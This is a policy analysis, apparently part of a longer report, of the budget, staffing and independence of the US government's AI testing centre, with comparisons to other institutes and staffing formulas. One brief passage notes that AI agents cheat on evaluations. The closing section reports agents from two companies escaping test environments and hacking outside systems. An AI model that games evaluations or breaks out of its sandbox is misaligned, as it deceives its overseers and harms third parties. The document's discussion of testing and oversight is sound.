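| Project BioShield's fund, 2004–13 | $5.6 billion set aside in advance | Delivery of a usable product | First large contract collapsed; Congress moved about 40% of the money |
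| PJM's capacity market | Electricity customers | Real emergencies, with penalties | Nearly a quarter of capacity failed in December 2022 |
| National Guard combat brigades | Yearly defence budget | Exercises and call-ups | Three brigades missed the Gulf War |
| Disaster medical teams | Yearly health budget | Training and deployments | Members' own hospitals need them in a pandemic |

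## What state are AI safety institutes and government technical teams in?

The American AI safety institute depends on a yearly appropriation, unlike Finland's and Switzerland's reserves, which have protected funding. It can test unreleased models only with their developers' consent. It has been renamed twice, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and has had no permanent director since July 2026.

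The staff of an AI safety institute test models all year, which keeps them in practice. They also serve as standby capacity that the government can turn to when a model does something alarming.

### What an institute needs

Evaluators are the hardest staff to replace. They test whether a model has skills that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software, and try to get past the model's safeguards. They have to keep writing new tests, because a model that has already seen the questions will score too well. They also have to notice when AI agents cheat on evaluations, a problem the US centre covers on its research blog. For example, an agent might find an answer online, which doesn't show that it could work the answer out.

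One example of the work is a chemistry test from October 2026, which Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts chose 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale tried them on about 30 leading models. The models typically got about half right, and the best about two-thirds. They still answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous.

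The first test appeared 20 months after Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, a long time in a field where companies replace their models every few months. Scale says it could now build similar tests in any field the government chooses, which would give the centre some surge capacity. But the centre would still need its own experts to judge the results, especially because Meta, which also makes AI models, owns almost half of Scale.

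An institute also needs computing power, mainly to run long tests many times. A company can supply much of it for tests of its own private model, but the institute has to find its own machines to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

Access matters most before a model's release, while the company can still fix what the evaluators find. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The US centre still tests unreleased models from both companies and Google DeepMind, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

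Some of this work needs secure facilities. A test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may contain classified information, and foreign spies would want access to unreleased models and lists of the models' weaknesses.

Finally, an institute needs companies to trust it with their secrets and the public to trust that it will not protect those companies. These needs can conflict, because a company may share less if it expects an embarrassing report. Without the companies' trust, even an institute with excellent evaluators could test only models already on sale.

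### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), the centre would stay within the agency and become the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

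The centre's duties changed along with its name. They now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to the centre's page on the NIST website. An office that promotes an industry abroad may find it awkward to publish bad news about it.

The third name, adopted in autumn 2026, probably means less. President Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The partnership with Scale has continued under all three names.

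### What $10 million buys

Congress gave the centre the same amount for fiscal year 2026 as it had in 2024. The instructions accompanying the law allow it "up to $10,000,000", according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. NIST could therefore spend less and still follow the instructions. They also set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole.

At GAO's average cost of $215,000 an employee, $10 million would pay for about 46 people, with nothing left for computing or secure rooms.

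The centre has somewhat more than that for now. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. The extra money comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. When the loan runs out, the centre will lose a third of its funding unless Congress replaces the money. The loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff, as the 2006 bird flu supplement was.

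NIST has little room to make up the difference. Its main research account grew by $392 million in 2026, but budget slides from NIST (2026) show that money for its own laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The whole increase went to outside projects that members of Congress had chosen.

The administration has not defended the low figure, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop 2026). Several bills would raise its funding, but none had become law when ABC News reported on the centre in November.

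### Who left, and who stayed

The US AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Later that month, NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent hires with few legal protections, were expecting to be dismissed (Axios, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported a plan to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff and judged that the institute was effectively finished. The institute was especially vulnerable to these cuts because it was little more than a year old, so anyone it had hired from outside government was a recent hire.

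That prediction was wrong. NIST dismissed about 70 people in March, far fewer than 500, and the institute kept testing. In July 2026 Transformer reported that the centre was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment work at OpenAI.

But NIST lost expertise that the centre might have drawn on. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2025 that about ten staff had left NIST's computer security division in a single round of departures, in addition to more prominent staff who had left. A former homeland security official expected a "loss of critical institutional knowledge" that would be hard to replace. Nobody appears to have published a full count of departures from the AI centre itself, so it is hard to say how much of its early experience remains.

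Instability in the leadership is easier to document. In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer links the removal to the administration's conflict with Anthropic, as does The Hill, according to PYMNTS's summary of its report.

A director who used to work for a company that the centre tests may still hold shares in it or favour old colleagues. But most people with deep experience of the strongest models gained it at one of a few companies, so a government that disqualifies them will have very few candidates left. Governments usually handle such conflicts of interest by making officials sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer.

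Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, came from government instead. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and was advising the deputy commerce secretary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). He resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In November, ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent head.

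The acting director is Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who took over NIST at the end of June and also has to run the rest of the agency. Raman therefore has more standing than Fall had but much less time for the centre. The same lack of time followed the White House's merger of its pandemic directorate in 2018. An acting head can keep tests running but is less well placed to negotiate new agreements with companies or persuade researchers to join.

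### Testing without publishing

In June 2026 the administration told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while officials carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the original Wall Street Journal report.

That order moved some of the testing elsewhere. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to a letter from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with AI companies and researchers. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible. He cited its public reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had helped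 American businesses decide what to avoid.

Some results may be worth keeping secret, because a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into power stations would help attackers, and secret test questions stay usable for longer. The NSA also has secure facilities and experienced hackers, which a centre with $10 million could not easily match. The government as a whole may therefore have gained capacity to test for cyber risks in 2026, even as the centre's public role shrank. The order's classified tests don't cover chemical or biological risks, though.

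The halt may also be limited to American models, with the administration still allowing reports on Chinese ones. The centre's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Wall Street Journal's report. Blocking only reports on American models would protect secrets about them, but it would also spare American companies from criticism.

Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to ABC News. In November the administration declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, despite a September agreement reached after a lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

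Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the centre's tests are any good. The reserve cargo ships proved less ready at sea than they looked on paper, and a testing team could have the same problem without anyone noticing. Closed-door reviews by cleared experts could provide some of the scrutiny that publication would. Secrecy may also make hiring harder, since many researchers want credit for their work.

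### Advice that few had to follow

The centre played only a small part in the biggest AI decisions of summer 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended mainly on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

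The AI centre's work was plainly relevant to the decisions at hand, which Goldman thought was not true of the Office of Technology Assessment's studies. But no law requires officials or companies to listen to the centre. The White House also did not name it among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, according to a CNBC report relayed by PYMNTS.

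Transformer adds that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This suggests that the American centre found fewer, but companies decide what goes into those documents. The centre may also have reported weaknesses privately, particularly after the administration told it to stop publishing.

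### Closer to the White House

In November 2026 two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force. CBS News had reported the group's creation in October in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

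Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, ABC News reported.

The critics are right that an informal arrangement offers little protection. If a written rule required the centre to send its findings to the White House and Congress at the same time, for example, suppressing a result would leave a trace, while an informal request to soften the findings probably would not. But the new arrangement can't have caused the halt in publishing, which began about five months before the report. The centre had already lost much of its independence while it formally answered only to the Commerce Department.

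After the dispute over Mythos and Fable, direct access to the White House might also help the centre's findings reach decision-makers. The pandemic office had similar access under Biden, but that did not keep it staffed under Trump.

Closeness to political leaders does not necessarily ruin an institute. In Britain, Jade Leung is both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute still publishes research. The evidence so far favors the critics' view of the American arrangement, because neither new money nor a permanent director had followed by the time of the report. A larger budget request and a return to publishing would be good reasons to reconsider this assessment.

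### Britain's larger institute

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has a budget of about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to national supercomputers.

Published comparisons with the American centre differ. ABC News gives the American centre about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both can be right. At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million:

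$86 million ÷ $10 million ≈ 8.6

$86 million ÷ $15 million ≈ 5.7

The first calculation uses only the American centre's yearly appropriation, and the second adds this year's share of the loan. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. If so, it also has more money per person, some of which could pay for computing and outside research.

British funding is also easier to plan around. The government's 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and included £240 million for the institute. A later government can change those plans, but the institute's managers can offer a researcher a three-year project with more confidence than their American counterparts.

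The British institute has some of the same weaknesses. No law established it, companies give it access voluntarily, and it can't order them to change a model. In September 2025 it also got an interim director, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. This seems to have done less harm than in the United States, probably because the institute had more senior staff and steadier political support.

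The British and American institutes have agreed to share research and testing. This gives the United States some protection if its own centre falls behind, but only while British officials are willing to help and companies keep giving them access. The American government could not count on a foreign institute to test a model using American secrets.

### Brussels and Singapore

The European Commission's AI Office has legal power over companies, unlike the American and British institutes. It opened in 2024 and grew to more than 125 staff, many of them lawyers and policy officials. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and, since August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

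Those powers make the office less dependent on companies' goodwill, but it still needs people who can evaluate the models it demands. Its legal duties also give it steady work, which should protect it from looking idle. But routine enforcement may leave its technical staff with no time to spare in an emergency.

Singapore took a cheaper route by basing its institute at a university. In 2022 its government set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University with S$50 million, and in 2024 it made the centre the country's AI safety institute. If the money lasts five years, that is S$10 million a year, somewhat less than the American centre's yearly appropriation. University researchers can keep their skills current through ordinary academic work, much as Switzerland's part-time supply experts do through their jobs in industry. But a university centre is further from the officials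 who would have to act on its findings.

### The AI hiring drive and its reversal

AI safety institutes compete for staff with both industry and the rest of government. The American centre has tried several routes, including ordinary federal jobs, guest researchers and work with non-profit groups, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

In 2025 the main US federal civil service pay scale stopped at $195,200, while leading AI companies often paid experienced researchers several times that in salary and shares. Yet the British institute has advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, so even its best-paid researchers earn slightly less than the US maximum. Pay therefore can't be the main reason Britain has built the larger team. Having the money to create more posts, and a good prospect of keeping them, probably matters more.

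President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI started a government-wide drive to recruit specialists. By July 2024 agencies had hired more than 200 people. The Department of Homeland Security planned an "AI Corps" of 50.

Many of these people were still on probation when the Trump administration began dismissing recent hires in February 2025. Probation usually lasts one year, or two for some appointments, so it covered most people who had joined late in the drive. The administration chose probationary staff largely because they were easier to dismiss, not because anyone had judged their skills unnecessary. Dismissing the newest staff first does the most damage to the skills the government has most recently decided it lacks, which in this case included AI expertise. Frazier (2025) warned of this at the time in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* and argued that the cuts planned at NIST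 would probably delay Trump's own goals for AI.

### The end of 18F

On 1 March 2025 the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, closed 18F, its digital team of about 90 designers, engineers and other specialists. Since 2014 the team had helped agencies build websites and software and advised them on how to buy technology without overpaying.

Fees can show that an office is useful to its customers, but they don't protect it from a parent agency that wants to cut staff. Other agencies regularly paid 18F for its work, so it did not depend mainly on its own appropriation, which should have made it safer than the Office of Technology Assessment. Its parent agency could still close it without a vote in Congress, and officials classed it as non-critical.

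The closure also removed standby capacity. An agency whose new website failed could bring in 18F's staff within weeks because they already worked for the government. A private contractor can do much of the same work, but the agency first has to write and award a contract, which is difficult without technical staff.

Trump turned a sister team, the US Digital Service, into the US DOGE Service in January 2025, and about 40 of its staff lost their jobs the next month. Another 21 then resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to compromise government systems.

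### Tech Force

Within ten months of closing 18F, the government was recruiting technologists again. In December 2025 the federal Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 people, mainly early in their careers, for two years each. It offered roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Technology companies agreed to lend some managers and to consider the recruits for jobs afterwards.

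The plan deals with pay better than many earlier schemes. Its 1,000 people would be about five times the number the AI hiring drive had brought in by July 2024. Short terms may also attract people who would never apply for a permanent government job. 18F and the US Digital Service also used short terms, usually two years, which managers could extend to four.

But this kind of capacity runs down quickly on two-year terms unless agencies keep hiring. To keep 1,000 posts filled, they would have to hire an average of 500 people a year. If each newcomer needs six months to get a security clearance and learn how the agency works, a quarter of every term goes on preparation, and 1,000 posts provide the equivalent of 750 fully productive people. With four-year terms, the same posts would provide the equivalent of 875, and agencies would need only 250 recruits a year.

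If most of the first group start in the same few months, agencies will lose most of them at about the same time two years later, much as masks bought in one batch expire at the same time. Staggering the start dates would solve this but slow the initial build-up.

Tech Force recruits can't directly replace the people agencies dismissed in 2025. A good young engineer can modernise a benefits system, but testing the strongest AI models takes experience that few people have early in their careers. Some recruits might gain it by working beside senior evaluators at the AI centre, if the evaluators stay long enough to teach them.

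## What do these cases imply for funding AI safety institutes and technical staff?

Warehouses and missile production lines are an imperfect guide to AI safety institutes. Institute staff test models every month, so an institute is more like 3M's mask factories than a stockpile of antidotes. This routine work has some value even if no crisis comes.

The break-even test for holding capacity needs one change to allow for this:

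h − v < p × q × (R + D × m)

Here v is the yearly value of the routine work, h is the yearly holding cost, and the right-hand side is still the loss that holding the capacity is expected to prevent each year. If routine testing is worth $12 million a year, an institute that costs $20 million a year has to prevent only $8 million in expected losses a year to justify its budget. Someone who thinks an AI crisis is unlikely could therefore still support most of that budget.

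But v depends on people using the results. When the administration stopped the American centre from publishing its model reviews in June 2026, it made the centre's everyday work less useful to everyone outside government.

Unlike the skills needed to make Fogbank, AI skills also survive outside government. If the centre closed, its evaluators would probably find similar work at AI companies or private testing firms and stay in practice. The government would lose their security clearances, its testing agreements with companies and its contacts between agencies. The strongest case for standby money is to preserve these, because they are slow to rebuild.

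The response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in spring 2026 shows why contacts matter. The White House hastily set up a task force, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Weeks after the model's release, the federal cybersecurity agency still had no access to it, and a larger testing team alone would not have solved that problem.

### Tests that expire

An institute's tests can go out of date faster than stockpiled masks. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, when leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. A team that spent those eight months practising on its old tests would have become much less useful, even if it had kept all its staff.

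The Institute for Progress is more optimistic and expects the centre's tests to "run for many years before needing major updates", which would let the centre build them first and then move engineers to other work. That could be true of some tests. If a model passes a test of whether it can help make a particular nerve agent, the result is still a warning years later. But once every strong model passes, a safety institute needs a harder test to find out how much more the models can do.

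The number of people needed to keep tests current follows the same formula as the cost of replacing masks:

staff needed = number of tests × person-years to build each ÷ useful life in years

Suppose an institute maintains 12 large tests, and each takes one and a half person-years to build. If the tests last three years, six people can keep them current. If they last one year, the institute needs 18 people, and if they last eight months, it needs 27.

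### The smallest useful team

A testing team's minimum sustaining rate is the smallest staff and workload that let it keep its tests current, examine new models on time and continue working despite ordinary resignations.

Resignations also set a minimum team size. Suppose a team covers four fields, and each specialist has a 25% chance of leaving in a given year. With one specialist per field, the team has a 68% chance of losing all its specialists in at least one field within the year. With two per field the chance is 23%, and with three it is 6%. These figures assume that people leave independently and that nobody replaces them during the year. The true risk may be higher, because colleagues sometimes leave together, as 21 staff of the former US Digital Service did in 2025.

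The budget below is an invented example, except for the cost of $350,000 per person, which comes from the Institute for Progress and covers salary and overheads. The tests last one year.

| Item | Staff | Yearly cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing ageing tests | 18 | 6.3 |
| Testing new models | 8 | 2.8 |
| Computing and security engineers | 4 | 1.4 |
| Management and support | 5 | 1.75 |
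| Computing | | 3.0 |
| Secure rooms | | 2.0 |
| Outside specialists | | 1.25 |
| Total | 35 | 18.5 |

The total depends most on how long the tests are assumed to stay useful. If they lasted three years, it would fall to $14.3 million, slightly less than the centre's actual 2026 funding. If they lasted eight months, it would rise to about $21.7 million. The computing figure is also uncertain. The Institute for Progress budgets computing at only 8% of staff and overhead costs, which would be about $1 million for this team, but long tests of AI agents could cost far more.

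If the budget fell to $10 million, a manager would probably protect the tests of new models, because companies are waiting for the results, and cut work that has no deadline. Dropping the secure rooms and outside specialists, halving the computing and losing 11 of the 18 people who build tests would save $8.6 million. The team could no longer do classified work, and it would struggle to test large open-weight models on its own machines. Its seven remaining test builders could keep fewer than five of the 12 tests current.

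Outsiders would notice little change, because the team would still examine as many models as before. But it would have lost most of its surge capacity. In an emergency, test builders can put their work aside for a few weeks to help investigate a dangerous model. This would let the full team increase the number of investigators from eight to 26, but only to 15 after the cuts.

The Institute for Progress has estimated the cost of a wider role than this, which includes work on standards and foreign AI. Its "limited" version costs $26 million a year and its "equipped" version $84 million. The limited version keeps basic tests for weapons and hacking risks but drops hackathons and joint work with DARPA, the defence research agency. It also couldn't add AI incident response plans to industry standards, which seems a bad cut for a body meant partly for emergencies.

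### A unanimous vote to decide later

The House bill, H.R. 9363, would pay for roughly the minimum team in the example. It would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The amount does not rise with prices, so at 3% annual inflation it would be worth about $17 million by the sixth year. The law would also expire five years after it took effect, probably before the sixth year ended.

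The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call reported that he said nobody could yet know the right amount. The chairman, Brian Babin, thought funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments" but did not want to endanger the bill (Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that stops new bills from authorising more than a set ceiling, currently $20 million.

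The House Science Committee record lists successful amendments that added work but no funding. They cover standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that carry out AI research.

| Proposal or budget | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for 2026 | Up to 10 |
| H.R. 9363 | 20 |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | 26 |
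| President's request for 2027 | 27 |
| Institute for Progress, equipped version | 84 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 100 |

The bill would therefore authorise less than the administration requested. Members of the House can object to an appropriation that exceeds its authorisation, so the bill, although meant to protect the centre, might make it harder for the centre to get $27 million.

The bill also limits the centre to 15 "critical technical experts", whom it could hire outside the normal pay rules at up to the vice president's official salary, about $290,000. Obernolte offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 too. The wording is loose enough that a lawyer might read the limit as covering the centre's whole staff, but legislators debated it as a limit on the experts alone. Removing it would achieve little without more money. If overheads rise in proportion to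 salary, as in the Institute for Progress's model, 15 experts at the maximum salary would cost nearly $8 million a year, about 40% of the authorised budget.

Modern Action, a bill-tracking site, still listed the committee vote as the latest action in August, and there was no sign of a full House vote by early December. Congress has passed none of the regular spending bills for 2027. A stopgap law keeps agencies at 2026 funding levels until 11 December, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. Such laws normally bar agencies from starting new activities, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary*. The centre would therefore have trouble expanding even if NIST found the money.

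The next full budget may not help, because the House's 2027 spending bill would cut NIST's budget by $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Some of that cut could fall on the outside projects that increased the 2026 budget rather than on NIST's own staff.

### OpenAI wants the tests funded

In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went to Washington to ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's AI testing. OpenAI wanted the programme to add scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). On the same trip Altman argued against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*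 treats the distinction between funding tests and requiring approval as the whole argument.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in that combination. Voluntary tests give a company free expert help in finding weaknesses, and a good result reassures customers. The company still makes the final decision on release. A respected voluntary programme also makes compulsory approval look less necessary.

None of this makes the request for money wrong. Any future approval system would need the same evaluators, so people who favour compulsory approval have as much reason as OpenAI to fund them. Congress can fund the evaluators without accepting the second request.

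### A law, and money that lasts

Transformer argues that putting the centre into law would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and that the added stability might attract talent. H.R. 9363 would also guarantee the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy. The pandemic office also had a legal basis and a guaranteed role, but it still lost its staff.

A law can at least make neglect visible. The bill requires a yearly report to two congressional committees on the centre's budget and any staffing gaps, so a missing report would be a warning. The reporting requirements for the centre's findings are weaker. The director "may" publish evaluations and send assessments directly to two White House offices, but the bill does not require a copy to go to Congress. Requiring one, classified where necessary, would be an easy improvement.

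Multi-year funding would probably do more for recruitment than the law would. Congress could appropriate $60 million that stays available for three years, instead of $20 million for one year. The centre could then offer three-year posts and keep working through a stopgap budget. Project BioShield shows that Congress can still redirect money it has promised, and Bayview shows that steady payments can support a factory that doesn't work. Three years is short enough to limit the risk of supporting a team that doesn't work, provided somebody tests the team before renewing the money.

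The Institute for Progress suggests using the Commerce Department's fund for non-recurring expenses. Like other one-off sources, it could sensibly pay for one-off costs such as secure rooms or computers, but not for permanent staff.

### Who else could pay?

AI companies could easily afford the tests. If ten developers split the $84 million cost of the equipped version equally, each would pay $8.4 million a year. But companies now take part voluntarily, so charging them for each test would penalise those that cooperate. An institute that depended on these fees might also hesitate to upset the companies that paid it most. A compulsory levy on every developer above a certain size would avoid both problems, as long as companies couldn't reduce their payments after a bad report. The levy would need a new law, and Finland's experience suggests that the law should let it rise with costs.

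Donations would be a worse substitute. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST. The Institute for Progress sees the foundation as a way to pay for fellowships and joint projects, but still wants Congress to fund the core work. That is the right division because donors can stop giving at any time.

Other government agencies could also buy evaluations from the centre under existing law. An agency that wants to use an AI model for benefits claims or military planning has a practical reason to know its weaknesses. Regular customers would make the centre's routine work more valuable and give it defenders outside its own department. The Office of Technology Assessment lacked such defenders in Congress. But 18F closed even though it had paying customers, and too much work for other agencies could leave no staff free in an emergency.

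The contracts could let the centre pause paid work in a crisis. A similar clause deterred drug companies from using BARDA's vaccine factories, but an agency waiting a month for a report has much less to lose than a company whose medicine loses its production slot.

Some members of Congress may also become regular users. In November 2026, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety. They plan to bring developers, independent experts and officials together quickly after serious incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). This is a promising start, since only 31 members served on OTA's board in its whole history, but a caucus has no money to give.

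Congress also needs staff who can understand what the centre tells it. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding Congress's technical staff partly because six large technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members. That is about 357 lobbyists, twice the number of people GAO expected to have on its science team in 2025. The two groups do different jobs, but the comparison suggests that members are likely to hear the companies' explanations first.

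### Borrowed experts and private testers

A reserve of outside experts would be the cheapest way to add surge capacity. Paying 30 specialists $1,500 a day for 20 days a year would cost the centre $900,000, less than three full-time staff. The specialists' ordinary jobs would keep their skills current.

In a serious AI incident, though, the companies would need the same people, much as hospitals need their own nurses in a pandemic. The centre could therefore recruit mainly from universities and non-profit groups. It could also obtain clearances in advance and use the 20 days for joint exercises. The centre would still need permanent staff to direct the reservists, so a reserve can't replace the minimum team.

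Private evaluators can hire faster than the government and pay more. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would rely on them heavily. According to Transformer, the largest developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. In July a separate House bill took up the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

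An auditor that depends on a developer's business may be too lenient. Government evaluators could repeat a random sample of the audits and withdraw licences from auditors that missed serious problems. That requires the government to keep experts at least as good as the auditors, which Britain's defence ministry failed to do with its submarine builder. The draft would put the centre in charge of licensing, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would authorise $300 million over three years. Private testing would therefore change the government team's work, but the government would still need the team.

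### Reasons to doubt the investment

The centre most clearly duplicates other agencies' work in cybersecurity, where the National Security Agency (NSA) is far better equipped. Sceptics are right that spending a larger budget on copying the NSA would be wasteful. The Energy Department also knows more about nuclear weapons than the centre could. H.R. 9363 directs the centre to avoid unnecessary overlap with NIST's other AI work, but that clause doesn't mention these agencies. The centre should borrow their expertise and concentrate on what none of them does regularly, such as comparing models across several kinds of risk.

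Money also won't make the centre independent. A bigger team that reports informally to the White House could produce better findings that nobody else sees. If Congress can't get copies, the case for $100 million a year becomes much weaker, because the extra capacity would serve only the officials who choose to consult it.

The government also can't match industry pay. Kratsios, the White House science director, acknowledged in July 2026 that evaluators could easily earn more in private companies and suggested "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre can offer evaluators access to several companies' unreleased models, which no single company can. Even if everyone finished a four-year tour, a quarter of the staff would still leave each year, so each field would need at least three specialists and a steady supply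 of recruits.

A crisis may also take a form that the tests don't cover. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its agents had also escaped test environments and reached other organisations' systems. These escapes began during the companies' own testing, so a government check just before release could have come too late to prevent them.

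This is a good argument against building a large stock of specialised tests, but a weaker one against paying for people, because investigators who understand how agents behave would be useful in an incident nobody had predicted. Officials could check whether the centre has such people by running a surprise exercise. They could give the team a week to explain why an unfamiliar model had misbehaved, choosing a fault that none of the existing tests would detect.
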